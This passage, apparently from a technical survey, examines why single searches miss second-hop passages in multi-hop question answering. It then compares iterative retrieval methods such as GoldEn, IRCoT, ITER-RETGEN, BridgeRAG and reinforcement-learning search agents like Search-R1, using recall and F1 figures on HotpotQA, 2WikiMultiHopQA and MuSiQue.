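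This labeling would create a large gap even if the two passages were equally easy to find. If a search found each one independently with a probability of 62.4%, the average of the two figures, it would find at least one for 85.8% of questions and both for 38.9%, close to what Qi and colleagues measured. Their result shows that one search usually fails to find both passages, but not that the missing one is the second-hop passage. The evidence for that comes from experiments such as Kumar's, where the labels don't depend on rank.

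Qi and colleagues also showed that the same search engine could find the harder passage with better queries. They replaced the question with two ideal queries, one for each passage, and took five results from each. Recall of the harder passage rose by 49 percentage points.

Taking more results from the original search is much less efficient. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) reports BM25 recall on a 2019 copy of Wikipedia for two benchmarks, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, most of which need only one passage.

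| Passages retrieved | HotpotQA recall | Natural Questions recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9% | 21.8% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 55.7% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 86.1% | 93.6% |

HotpotQA starts slightly ahead and then falls behind, as we would expect if the search finds one gold passage early and the other much later or never. Even 1,000 results miss about 14% of the evidence. If those passages were as long as the ones in Kang and Li's experiments, the reader would receive about 174,000 words for a single question.

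### How much newer embedding models help

Published results for embedding models on the full corpus often use nDCG@10, which gives a gold passage at rank i a credit of 1/log₂(i + 1) and divides the total by the highest possible total. A search that ranks one of two gold passages first and misses the other scores 1 / (1 + 0.631) = 0.613. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) collects HotpotQA scores from earlier papers. BM25 scored 0.603, about what a search would score if it did this on every question. Two older embedding models scored 0.456 and 0.584, while BGE-M3, from 2024, reached 0.714 out of a possible 1.

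*SQuTR* (2026) tests search with spoken questions and includes a stronger model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In the best of the five test conditions, the model had a recall@10 of 0.764 on HotpotQA. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first gold passage, was 0.895.

These two numbers imply that the search found both gold passages for between 53% and 63% of questions. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.895 means that at least 89.5% of questions had a gold passage in the top ten. Combined with a recall of 0.764 and two gold passages per question, that gives the range. At least 37% of questions were still missing a gold passage. BM25 found both passages for 37% of questions in 2019, so embeddings seem to have helped a great deal, though the comparison is only approximate because the newer result may come from a smaller corpus.

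Longer chains remain very difficult for a single search. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a smaller model from the same family, with the question as the only query. It put the whole evidence chain in the top five for 18.9% of MuSiQue questions. They also built a harder benchmark, HotpotQA-Long, by following Wikipedia links to extend bridge questions to chains of three to five passages. Searching a corpus of 554,812 passages, the model put the whole chain in the top five for one of the benchmark's 300 test questions (0.3%). The benchmark is close to a worst case by design, because its questions name only the starting entity and Qiu and colleagues removed any question whose last passage BM25 could find from the question alone.

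### When one search is enough

A single search can find the second-hop passage if the question contains other details from it. One HotpotQA question in the paper by Qi and colleagues asks for a song released on 15 January 1999 by a group with three named members. The answer is "Blue (Da Ba Dee)" by Eiffel 65. The question names neither the song nor the group, but a search can match the release date to the song's passage without first identifying the group. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA questions with both passages in front of them, which makes such overlaps likely.

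Sometimes the question contains the title of the second-hop passage. Bacellar used the title's presence to predict whether the question alone would be a good query, and the prediction matched the measured results for more than 95% of questions on each of three benchmarks. A search with the question alone can still find the passage when the title is missing. None of the 303 MuSiQue questions in the experiment contained the second-hop title, but the search put that passage in the top five for 64.4% of them. On 570 HotpotQA questions, the figure was 85.6%.

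Both percentages come from favorable conditions, since the experiment used small pooled corpora and included only questions for which a search had already found the first-hop passage. In a small pool, a vague description can be enough to find a passage. If the passage about Henry Edwards were the only one about a film director, a search for the director of *Aylwin* would probably find it, but each added passage about another director could outrank it.

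The reader can also do without the second-hop passage if the first-hop passage mentions the answer. If the passage about *Kiss and Tell* had added that its star later became Chief of Protocol, the system could have answered from that passage alone. 2WikiMultiHopQA rules out such cases when its program generates compositional questions, but HotpotQA does not. Full-chain coverage would still count the search in this example as a failure because a gold passage was missing.

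## Do comparison questions fail in the same way?

Comparison questions mostly do not fail in the same way. A plain comparison question names both entities it asks about, so a single search can match a name in each gold passage, though it can still miss one of the passages for other reasons. Bridge-comparison questions are the exception. They compare two people or things without naming them, so each question has two bridge entities to find.

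### HotpotQA's 2018 baseline by question type

Yang and colleagues reported their baseline's scores on the HotpotQA dev set separately for each question type.

| Question type | F1, ten supplied passages | F1, full-wiki search | EM, ten supplied passages | EM, full-wiki search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 59.09 | 30.42 | 43.41 | 19.76 |
| Comparison | 55.05 | 50.70 | 48.55 | 43.87 |

Moving to full-wiki search reduced F1 by almost half on bridge questions but by only 8% on comparison questions. The reader was the same model in both settings, so the losses come from the passages it received. Yang and colleagues say comparison questions lose less because they usually name both of the entities being compared.

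However, F1 probably understates how often the search failed. The answer to a comparison question is often yes or no, or one of two names in the question, so a reader with only half the evidence can guess correctly about half the time.

Retrieval results avoid this problem. In the BM25 search by Qi and colleagues, the top ten results included both gold passages for 36.91% of all dev questions and 27.88% of non-comparison questions. Since about a fifth of the questions are comparisons, the search must have found both passages for roughly 72% of the comparisons. Comparison questions were therefore much easier than bridge questions, but the search still missed at least one gold passage for more than a quarter of them.

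Newer systems do better on small corpora. In *BridgeRAG*, Bacellar measured a recall@5 of 0.996 on 244 comparison questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. That system ran several searches over 6,119 passages and used a language model to rank the results, so a single search of all Wikipedia would probably find fewer of the gold passages. Kumar's AUC of about 0.97 for both gold passages also suggests that neither is especially hard to find.

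### How a search can miss a named entity

The reader needs both passages. If a search finds each one 90% of the time, independently, it finds both for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions. By the same calculation, the 72% for BM25 corresponds to finding each passage about 85% of the time. But the two searches are not really independent, because the passages compete for the same k places.

**One entity can fill the top k.** Suppose someone asks whether *Meet Corliss Archer* or *Our Miss Brooks*, another American radio comedy, began first. Under the word counts assumed earlier for the Kiss and Tell question, "Corliss" and "Archer" together add 17.1 points to a passage's score. Passages about the radio series, the television series, the film and the play could all score that much, and the one about the film's sequel would score 10.2 for "Corliss" alone. If "Miss" occurs in 100,000 passages and "Brooks"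 in 20,000, the passage about *Our Miss Brooks* scores 9.5 and comes sixth. A second mention of "Brooks" would raise its score to 11.6 and put it in the top five, so small differences in wording can change which passages are retrieved. Searching for each title separately keeps passages about one from crowding out passages about the other.

Several pages can share a name. One example in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* involves the 5th, 6th and 7th Earls of Exeter, all called John Cecil. The question gives the 7th Earl's full title, but if a user typed only "John Cecil", the search could not tell which earl they meant. HotpotQA largely avoids this problem because Yang and colleagues required workers to write complete entity names, so its scores are a poor guide to how often shared names cause trouble for real users.

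**A retrieved passage can lack the property being compared.** A search might find a passage about each of two film-makers, but only one of the passages might give a date of birth. The benchmarks mostly exclude such cases too, because HotpotQA's workers wrote their questions from the passages, and the program that generates 2WikiMultiHopQA checks that each passage contains the value to be compared.

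However, that check only matches text. When the dataset's creators read 100 training questions, they found eight in which the Wikipedia passage did not support the Wikidata fact. In one mismatch they describe, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, but the sentence selected from her article says only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. The sample covered all four question types, so the 8% rate is not specific to comparison questions.

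### Bridge-comparison questions hide two entities

The comparison question "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" has four gold passages. Two of them are about the directors, Damien Chazelle and Christopher Nolan, whom the question does not name. Nolan was born first, so the answer is *Tenet*.

Even if a search found each passage 90% of the time, it would find all four for only 66% of questions. If it found each film's passage 90% of the time and each director's passage half the time, it would find all four for 20%.

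*Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a question asking whether *The Gamecock* or *Monster A Go-Go* has the older director. An embedding search returned both films in its top five results, but the other three were irrelevant films, such as *The Capture of Bigfoot*. The passages on the two films would have been enough to compare their release dates, but the reader had no passage about any of the directors. It answered *The Gamecock*, while the expected answer was *Monster A Go-Go*.

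The expected answer is doubtful because *Monster A Go-Go* has two directors. Herschell Gordon Lewis was born in 1926, a year before Pasquale Festa Campanile, who directed *The Gamecock*. But the other director, Bill Rebane, was born in 1937, so using his birth year would make *The Gamecock* correct. A system would need five passages to detect the problem.

Bacellar's *BridgeRAG* results show how much harder it is to retrieve passages for bridge-comparison questions. On 235 of them, giving the ranking model the top passage from the first search raised recall@5 from 0.850 to 0.876. The other three question types did not improve, which fits the idea that bridge-comparison questions depend most on what the system has already found. However, the ranking model received only one such passage, and answering a bridge-comparison question requires the names from two.

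A recall of 0.876 still leaves many chains incomplete. If the score counts all four gold passages, the search missed an average of 0.5 per question. Assuming it always found the films, it retrieved the whole chain in the top five for between 50% and 75% of questions, depending on how often it missed both directors rather than one. For compositional questions, where recall was 0.970, it retrieved the whole chain at least 94% of the time.

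Bao and Shi found a similar problem when they tried to join the two hops in advance. Their system, IndexRAG, has a language model write facts that combine information from different documents, such as the birthplace of a film's director, and adds them to the index. These facts raised exact match by 5.7 points on compositional questions and 3.7 on inference questions, but by only 1.4 on comparisons and 0.2 on bridge-comparisons, where a fact about one director covers only half of the question.

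### Answer scores hide the missing passages

Answer scores show a very different pattern from recall. The table lists Bacellar's recall beside F1 scores from *Retrieval as Reasoning*, in which the reader model received either no passages or the results of a single search. The two papers used different systems, so only the order of the question types within each column can be compared.

| 2WikiMultiHopQA type | Recall@5, *BridgeRAG* | F1, no passages | F1, BM25 | F1, embeddings |
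|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.996 | 81.5 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Compositional | 0.970 | 52.3 | 63.2 | 67.7 |
| Inference | 0.958 | 64.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Bridge-comparison | 0.876 | 68.9 | 91.9 | 92.4 |

Bridge-comparison questions have the lowest recall but the second-highest F1. They usually have only two possible answers, and the reader already scored 68.9 without any passages, by guessing or recalling who directed the films. If a search found the whole chain for 60% of these questions and the reader guessed on the rest, the reader would still answer 80% correctly. The answer to a compositional question, such as a founder's name, is much harder to guess.

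The order of question types by accuracy changes again when the reader model can answer "I don't know." Zarrinkia and colleagues counted that answer as incorrect when they gave Llama-3.3-70B about 10,000 tokens retrieved through a graph of entities. With their basic prompt, the model answered about 79% of comparison questions correctly but only 26% of bridge-comparison questions, the lowest of the four types. A high score on bridge-comparison questions is therefore weak evidence that a system found the directors.

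Low scores can also be misleading about retrieval. The 2020 baseline for 2WikiMultiHopQA received every gold passage among its ten candidates, but its answer F1 was only 27.9 on comparison questions and 20.5 on bridge-comparison questions, compared with 59.9 on compositional questions. It identified the supporting sentences for bridge-comparison questions well, with an F1 of 89.2. The baseline's weakness was in working out the answer, and better search would not have fixed that.

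### Splitting the question in parallel or in sequence

A system can split a plain comparison into sub-questions before it searches. "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" becomes two sub-questions, one about each man's date of birth, and the system can search for both dates at once. It has to work through a bridge question, like the one about Kiss and Tell, one step at a time.

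Lee and Lim (2026), in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation*, built a system called DER-RAG that chooses between these two methods:

1. A language model labels the question as comparison or non-comparison. The prompt defines a comparison as a question that names at least two entities and asks for a direct comparison between them.
2. For a comparison, the model writes two sub-questions in a single call. It keeps words such as "film" or "song" from the original, which helps when several pages share a name.
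3. For any other question, the model writes the sub-questions one at a time and uses each answer in the next.

GPT-4o-mini mislabelled three of 600 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. These were usually bridge questions that mentioned two names, which it labelled as comparisons.

Such an error can make the answer to that question worse. In a separate test on a simpler system, Lee and Lim compared their method with writing every sub-question in advance. Writing the sub-questions in advance reduced F1 from 49.9 to 39.4 on the 200 MuSiQue questions, none of which are comparisons, and from 64.4 to 59.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On HotpotQA, F1 rose from 63.6 to 65.7, but with 200 questions a difference this small could be chance. If a mislabelled bridge question loses 10.5 points on average, as on MuSiQue, mislabelling 1% of questions would lower the overall score by only about 0.1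 points.

The opposite mistake, treating comparisons as sequences, can also hurt performance. When Lee and Lim removed the routing and answered every question in sequence, performance dropped notably on 2WikiMultiHopQA but changed little on HotpotQA and hardly at all on MuSiQue. The drop may be because they prompted the model to put the previous answer into the next sub-question, and knowing Einstein's date of birth doesn't help it find Lincoln's.

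The damage can be greater if a system uses the first passage as the next query. A passage about Einstein, for example, is likely to retrieve passages about other physicists rather than one about Lincoln. Bacellar's *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* found that on comparison questions, querying with the first passage instead of the question lowered the AUC for the other gold passage by 0.650. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, the resulting AUC was at most 0.35, which is worse than a random ordering.

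Bacellar also trained a router that uses cues such as comparison words and the number of names to decide when to add a sentence from the first passage to the query. Recall@5 for the second passage on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 0.842 to 0.898. Making the best choice for every question would have given 0.959, and Bacellar attributes 4.6 points of the shortfall to wrong routing. But those best choices were picked using the results, so a real router could not be expected to match that score.

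Neither of DER-RAG's two routes suits a bridge-comparison question, such as whether the director of *La La Land* or the director of *Tenet* was born earlier. Under the wording of DER-RAG's prompt, this is not a comparison, because the system must identify the directors first. Yet Lee and Lim count 82 of their 200 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA as comparisons. The benchmark's usual proportions would give about 50 to 60, so the 82 probably include many bridge-comparisons. Splitting the example in parallel produces "When was the director of *La La Land* born?" and the same question about *Tenet*. Each is still a bridge question, and a search for it can miss the director's passage. The sequential route does not solve this either, because the question needs four passages and DER-RAG never planned more than two sub-questions.

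When a question compares the directors of two films, the suitable method is to search for the films in parallel, read the directors' names, and then search for the directors in parallel. The system in *Retrieval as Reasoning* did this for *The Gamecock* and *Monster A Go-Go*, following links between pages that a language model had written in advance. Its F1 on bridge-comparison questions was 98.3, compared with 92.4 for a single embedding search.

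Models can struggle to work out such a plan themselves. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measured how well Llama-3.1-70B recovered the links between the reasoning steps of 498 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The model scored 0.976 on comparisons, 0.634 on compositional and inference questions, and 0.308 on bridge-comparisons.

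## How does iterative retrieval find the missing entity?

Iterative retrieval searches more than once, using earlier results to write each new query. Once the first-hop passage has revealed the bridge entity, the next query can include its name, which is usually the best clue to the second-hop passage. Methods differ mainly in how they produce the next query. A 2019 system used a small model trained to copy it from the retrieved text. Later systems prompted a language model to write it, and since 2025 researchers have trained language models by trial and error to decide what to search for and when to stop.

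### The basic loop

Most of these methods repeat the same four steps:

1. Search the corpus with the current query. The first query is the question or a part of it.
2. Read the results together with the question.
3. Identify the entity that the next step depends on.
4. Write a query that names this entity, and search again.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* that the first passage supplies the name that the second query needs, so the searches for a bridge question have to run in order. Only the query changes, so the index and the scoring formula can stay the same as in single-pass retrieval. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the model has an answer.

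With ideal queries, the Kiss and Tell question takes two rounds:

| Round | Query | Passage it should find | What the passage adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corliss Archer in the film Kiss and Tell | *Kiss and Tell*, the film | Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer |
| 2 | Shirley Temple | Shirley Temple | She was Chief of Protocol of the United States |

The first query leaves out "government" and "position", so the passage about village accountants in India, which matched only those two words, now scores zero. The second query matches the title of Temple's passage, which shared no words with the original question.

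A bare name can still be a poor query because it matches every passage that mentions the person, including those about *Kiss and Tell* and its sequel. Qi and colleagues found that an ordinary BM25 search for "George W. Bush" returned "George W. Bush Childhood Home" in the top ten but not the former president's own article. They fixed this by favoring titles. Their search engine multiplies the scores of title matches by 1.25, collects at least 50 candidates, and then multiplies a candidate's score by up to 1.5 if its title is the query or a part of it. The president's article then came first.

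### Copying the query from the text

Qi and colleagues built this search engine for GoldEn Retriever, their 2019 system for HotpotQA's full-wiki setting. "GoldEn" is short for "gold entity", and they described the task as querying for missing entities. Each round k has two steps:

q_k = G_k(q, C_k)

C_(k+1) = C_k + the top n results for q_k

Here q is the question, and C_k is all the text the system has collected before round k, so C_1 is just q. The query generator G_k is a small neural network, adapted from one that finds answers in documents. It selects a continuous stretch of C_k as the query q_k. GoldEn always runs two rounds and retrieves n = 5 passages in each, so the reader receives ten.

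To train the generators, Qi and colleagues needed examples of good queries, which HotpotQA doesn't include. A system could learn by trying queries and seeing which ones work, but they considered this too inefficient and unstable, especially in the second round, where the available text depends on the first query. Instead, they worked backwards from the gold passages:

1. Compare the text collected so far with the title and text of the gold passage that the system should find next, ignoring very common words.
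2. Find the longest overlaps, and take the stretch of collected text that contains the shared words.
3. Run each candidate query through the search engine and keep the one that ranks the gold passage highest. If several put it in the top five, use other criteria, such as query length.

The Kiss and Tell question shares "Corliss", "Archer", "film", "Kiss" and "Tell" with the film's passage, and all five words appear in the question's phrase "Corliss Archer in the film Kiss and Tell". The film's passage shares "Shirley Temple" with the title of Temple's passage. If a training search missed the gold passage, Qi and colleagues replaced the lowest-ranked result with it, so that the second generator would still have the right name to copy.

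The table compares GoldEn with a single search on the HotpotQA dev set. Both used the same search engine and gave ten passages to the same reader, so the queries account for the difference.

| Measure | Single search | GoldEn |
|---|---|---|
| Easier gold passage found | 87.85% | 89.91% |
| Both gold passages found | 36.91% | 61.01% |
| Both found, non-comparison questions only | 27.88% | 53.23% |
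| Answer F1 | 38.19 | 49.79 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from finding the harder passage. Comparison questions make up about a fifth of the dev set, so these figures imply that GoldEn also improved on them, finding both passages for about 92%, up from about 73%. For a question that compares the composers Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas, GoldEn can search for each name separately.

Qi and colleagues then replaced GoldEn's queries with the ideal ones. An ideal first query raised answer F1 by less than three points, from 49.79 to 52.53, and adding an ideal second query raised it by almost ten more, to 62.32, so the second query is the weaker step. GoldEn takes its first query from the question alone, but it takes the second from the question and five passages, which contain many names. For a question about the city that contains Yau Ma Tei North, its second query was "Yau Tsim Mong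 District of Hong Kong" when the ideal query was "Hong Kong".

A better query writer would probably achieve less than the ideal queries do, because Qi and colleagues derived those queries from the gold passages. For the question about the Eiffel 65 song released on 15 January 1999, the ideal second query was "Blue (Da Ba Dee)", which is the answer. They note that a person would more likely search for "Eiffel 65 song released 15 January 1999". GoldEn cannot produce that query unless those words appear together in the text.

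### Having a language model write the query

A language model can write a query in its own words and needs only a few worked examples in its prompt, whereas GoldEn's generators had to be trained on HotpotQA. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 became standard baselines.

**Self-Ask** has the model write follow-up questions. For the Kiss and Tell question, the first could be "Who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film Kiss and Tell?" The system searches with this question, and the model gets the answer, Shirley Temple, from the results. The model can then ask "What government position did Shirley Temple hold?" When it has no more follow-up questions, it answers the original question.

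Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, tested Self-Ask on 500 HotpotQA questions with an early GPT-3.5 model. Self-Ask scored an F1 of 55.2, compared with 44.7 for a single search followed by a direct answer. Most of that gain seems to come from reasoning in steps rather than from the extra searches, because the same model scored 53.9 when it searched once and wrote out its reasoning before answering. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Self-Ask scored 48.8, compared with 35.4 for the direct answer and 45.2 for written reasoning, so the extra searches may have helped a little more there.

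**IRCoT** uses the model's reasoning itself as the query. Its name refers to chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* sets out the procedure:

1. Search with the question and collect K passages, where K is between two and eight.
2. Have the model write the next sentence of its reasoning, and discard anything it writes after that sentence.
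3. Search with that sentence as the query, and add up to K passages to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a sentence contains "answer is:" or the model has taken eight steps.
5. Give the collected passages, at most 15, to a separate reader, which answers the question from scratch.

One HotpotQA question asks which 1935 MGM musical starred the tap-dancing soloist from *My Feet Keep Dancing*. Without searching, GPT-3 identified the soloist as Eleanor Powell, so its answer was wrong. With IRCoT, it correctly identified Fayard Nicholas and then the musical, *An All-Colored Vaudeville Show*.

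IRCoT with GPT-3 raised recall by 11.3 points on HotpotQA and 22.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA compared with a single BM25 search. Answer F1 rose by 7.1 and 13.2 points, respectively. Both methods could return up to 15 passages, so the gains did not come just from retrieving more text.

A whole sentence is a less focused query than a name. The sentence "Shirley Temple portrayed Corliss Archer in the film Kiss and Tell" contains the bridge entity, but it also repeats the question's distinctive words, so the passages about the film and its sequel still match it better than Temple's own passage does. Her passage now matches the query on her name, and a later sentence about her career would make a better query.

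**ITER-RETGEN**, the method Shao and colleagues propose, waits until the model has written a complete draft answer, then searches with the draft and the question together:

y_t = M(q, D(y_(t−1) + q))

In round t, D returns the top five passages for a query that joins the previous draft y_(t−1) to the question q. The language model M reads those passages and writes a new draft, y_t, with its reasoning. The first round has no previous draft, so it is ordinary RAG with written reasoning.

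Even a wrong draft can help the next search if it names the missing entity. One HotpotQA question asks how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The first search found the team's passage, which names the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and a passage about a different arena, which has 5,948 seats. The first draft combined the two and wrongly gave the Colisée's capacity as 5,948. Because the draft included the Colisée's name, the second search found the passage about it, and the next draft gave the correct figure, 3,677.

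In the first round, the retrieved passages contained the answer for 49.5% of HotpotQA questions. This rose to 66.1% in the second round but only to 67.1% by the seventh. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it rose from 29.0% to 45.2% and then leveled off. We would expect two-hop questions to need about one extra search. ITER-RETGEN's F1 on HotpotQA rose from 53.9 after one round to 58.6 after two. Those two rounds took two model calls, while Self-Ask averaged 3.2.

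### How these methods compare in 2026

Two papers from early 2026 compared all three methods with a single search. *CompactRAG* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions from each benchmark. *Reasoning in Trees* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B on 200 questions from each, and took some baseline scores from earlier papers. The table gives answer F1.

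| Method | HotpotQA, Llama 8B | HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA, Qwen 14B | 2Wiki, Llama 8B | 2Wiki, GPT-4o-mini | 2Wiki, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 30.3 | 56.9 | 58.0 | 24.4 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Self-Ask | 26.3 | 50.6 | 45.1 | 33.1 | 52.1 | 50.5 |
| IRCoT | 49.0 | 59.9 | 48.8 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| ITER-RETGEN | 52.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 58.4 | 55.2 |

Searching repeatedly doesn't guarantee a better answer. Only ITER-RETGEN beat a single search in all six tests, but with the two larger models its lead on HotpotQA was less than a point, which could easily be chance. Self-Ask did worse than a single search on HotpotQA with all three models. IRCoT helped Llama a great deal but hurt Qwen on both benchmarks. Shi and colleagues attribute the failures of repeated search partly to early mistakes that carry over into later steps.

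The large F1 gains with Llama are partly due to how the answers are worded. The single search scored an F1 of only 30.3 on HotpotQA, but a language model used as a judge accepted 50.8% of its answers. The judge accepted 65.2% of IRCoT's answers and 72.4% of ITER-RETGEN's, so both methods improve on the single search, but by less than the F1 scores suggest.

Small corpora also make a single search look better than it would on all of Wikipedia. Shi and colleagues searched only 1,877 passages for HotpotQA and 1,464 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. All three models date from 2024, so these results may not apply to the much stronger models available now.

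Bao and Shi reran IRCoT with embedding search instead of BM25. On its own, it scored an F1 of 62.5 on HotpotQA and 43.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Adding facts that a language model had combined in advance from different documents raised these scores to 68.7 and 61.2.

Repeated model calls are also slow and expensive. Yang, Wei and colleagues counted an average of 2,700 tokens per question for a single search, 6,900 for Self-Ask and 10,200 for IRCoT. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (November 2026) still calls iteration the simplest way to handle questions with several steps, and names delay as its main drawback.

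### Ranking candidates with the first-hop passage in view

Self-Ask, IRCoT and ITER-RETGEN put new information into the query but still rank each passage by its similarity to that query. In *BridgeRAG*, from April 2026, Bacellar also changes how the system ranks the results. The usual score s(q, c) compares the question q with a candidate passage c. BridgeRAG uses s(q, b, c), where b is the passage found by the first search. The procedure has five steps:

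1. Search with the question and take the top result as b.
2. Have a language model read q and b and write three short queries, each with a subject, a verb and an object. For Kiss and Tell, one might be "Shirley Temple held government position". Search with each and keep the best 15 passages overall.
3. Have the model name two key entities, such as the bridge entity and the target of the next hop. Search for each name and take five passages per search.
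4. Merge the results into a pool of at most 20 candidates. Have the model read q, b and the candidates and score each from 0 to 10 on whether it is the next passage needed.
5. Combine this ranking with the similarity ranking from step 2, giving the model's ranking about 90% of the weight, and return the top five passages.

Bacellar kept the candidate pool fixed and compared three ways of ranking it. The table gives recall@5.

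| Ranking method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the three written queries | 0.891 | 0.794 |
| Language model sees q and c | 0.944 | 0.809 |
| Language model sees q, b and c | 0.953 | 0.815 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a language model rank the passages. Showing the model the first-hop passage adds less than a point on either benchmark, although that passage had already helped find the candidates.

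Bacellar also tested whether the content of b mattered by replacing it with other text. On MuSiQue, recall@5 was 0.815 with b, 0.793 with the three written queries in its place, and 0.802 with the candidate least similar to those queries. Both replacements scored below the 0.809 reached with no extra text, so misleading context can be worse than none. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the written queries scored 0.949, which is about half of the benefit of the real passage. That result supports a weaker claim than Bacellar's, that the first-hop passage is only partly replaceable rather than irreplaceable.

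On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the full BridgeRAG system had a recall@5 of 0.9875. Each question has two gold passages, so it found both for at least 97.5% of questions. GoldEn found both for 61%, but it searched 5.2 million passages and BridgeRAG searched 9,811, so corpus size probably explains much of the difference. BridgeRAG needs three language model calls and six searches per question, which took four to five seconds on Bacellar's server.

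### Learning to search by trial and error

Prompted methods depend on how well a model can already search. Reinforcement learning trains the model to search by having it attempt many questions and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The model learns a search policy that determines when to search, what to search for and when to answer.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that many later papers build on. The model writes its reasoning, then marks the next piece of text as either a search query or a final answer. If it marks a query, the system pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the top three passages into the text, and the model continues from there. If it marks neither, the system inserts an instruction to rethink. The attempt ends when the model marks an answer or runs out of turns. For Kiss and Tell, the model could search for the film, read Temple's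 name in the results and search for her.

The prompt lets the model search any number of times, but nothing instructs it to look for a bridge entity. The model receives a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Any skill at naming the missing entity must come from this reward, because good queries tend to lead to correct answers.

*Search-R1* tests two training algorithms. The simpler one, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of attempt i is:

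A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes five attempts at the Kiss and Tell question and two of them end with "Chief of Protocol". The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The successful attempts have an advantage of 1.22 and the others −0.82. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts, including their queries, more likely and the text of the others less likely. If all five attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

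Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved passages from training, so the model learns only from text it wrote. Without this exclusion, exact match (EM) fell from 43.3% to 32.5% on HotpotQA and from 38.2% to 32.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The table gives EM for Qwen2.5-7B when it searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For the results shown, Search-R1 started with the base model, which had no earlier training to follow instructions, and trained it with PPO, which uses a second network to estimate expected rewards.

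| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 29.9% | 23.5% |
| IRCoT | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 24.2% | 27.3% |
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 38.2% |

The training data included questions from HotpotQA but none from 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the second column also shows that the skill transfers to another benchmark. IRCoT did much worse than a single search here, as it did with Qwen2.5-14B in the study by Shi and colleagues, though wordy answers may also have lowered its EM score.

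Part of Search-R1's gain could come from learning to give short answers in the expected form, which would help on any question. But on benchmarks that contributed no training questions, its gains over a single search were larger for multi-hop questions. It gained 14.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 13.8 on MuSiQue, compared with 5 to 7 points on TriviaQA and PopQA, where most questions are one-hop. Jin and colleagues also report that the model searched more often as training progressed. Both findings suggest that it learned to use repeated searches as well as how to phrase an answer.

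The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model. The base version scored only 2.9 points higher than a single search on HotpotQA and 4.7 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Rewards in later systems

Exact match gives no reward to a correct answer with a few extra words. Like *Search-R1*, *ReSearch* (2025) trains a model to search without examples of good reasoning, but it uses F1 as the main reward. According to Jayadas and colleagues, it also gives a reward of 0.1 to a wrong answer in the correct format.

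F1 is also a flawed reward because it gives partial credit to wrong answers that share words with the right one, such as "Chief of Staff", which scores 0.67. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives the F1 reward only if the model follows the required format, but this would still reward a well-formatted wrong answer. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) sets any F1 below 0.3 to zero, but "Chief of Staff" would keep its 0.67.

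Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, on MuSiQue to compare three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with the 0.1 minimum for correct format. They used three random seeds for each reward. Exact match was the worst reward for every seed, even when they scored the trained models by exact match. A small model rarely gets an answer exactly right, so in many groups every attempt would earn zero and the model would learn nothing from them. F1 can still give a partly correct answer a higher reward than a useless one. The best run raised average exact match across seven benchmarks from 9.2% to 35.2%, and a full training run cost about $120 to $140 in rented computing.

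The result may not hold for larger models. Jayadas and colleagues cite two other comparisons. F1 also worked better in one, which used a 7-billion-parameter model. Exact match worked better in the other, which used models of 3 billion parameters or more, and where models trained with F1 alone stopped giving final answers.

Other successors change the search itself. According to *R²-Searcher* (2026), ZeroSearch uses a language model in place of the search engine during training. The October 2026 system lets the model send up to four queries at once, returns three passages for each, and allows up to four rounds of searching. This would suit a bridge-comparison question, which needs two pairs of parallel searches.

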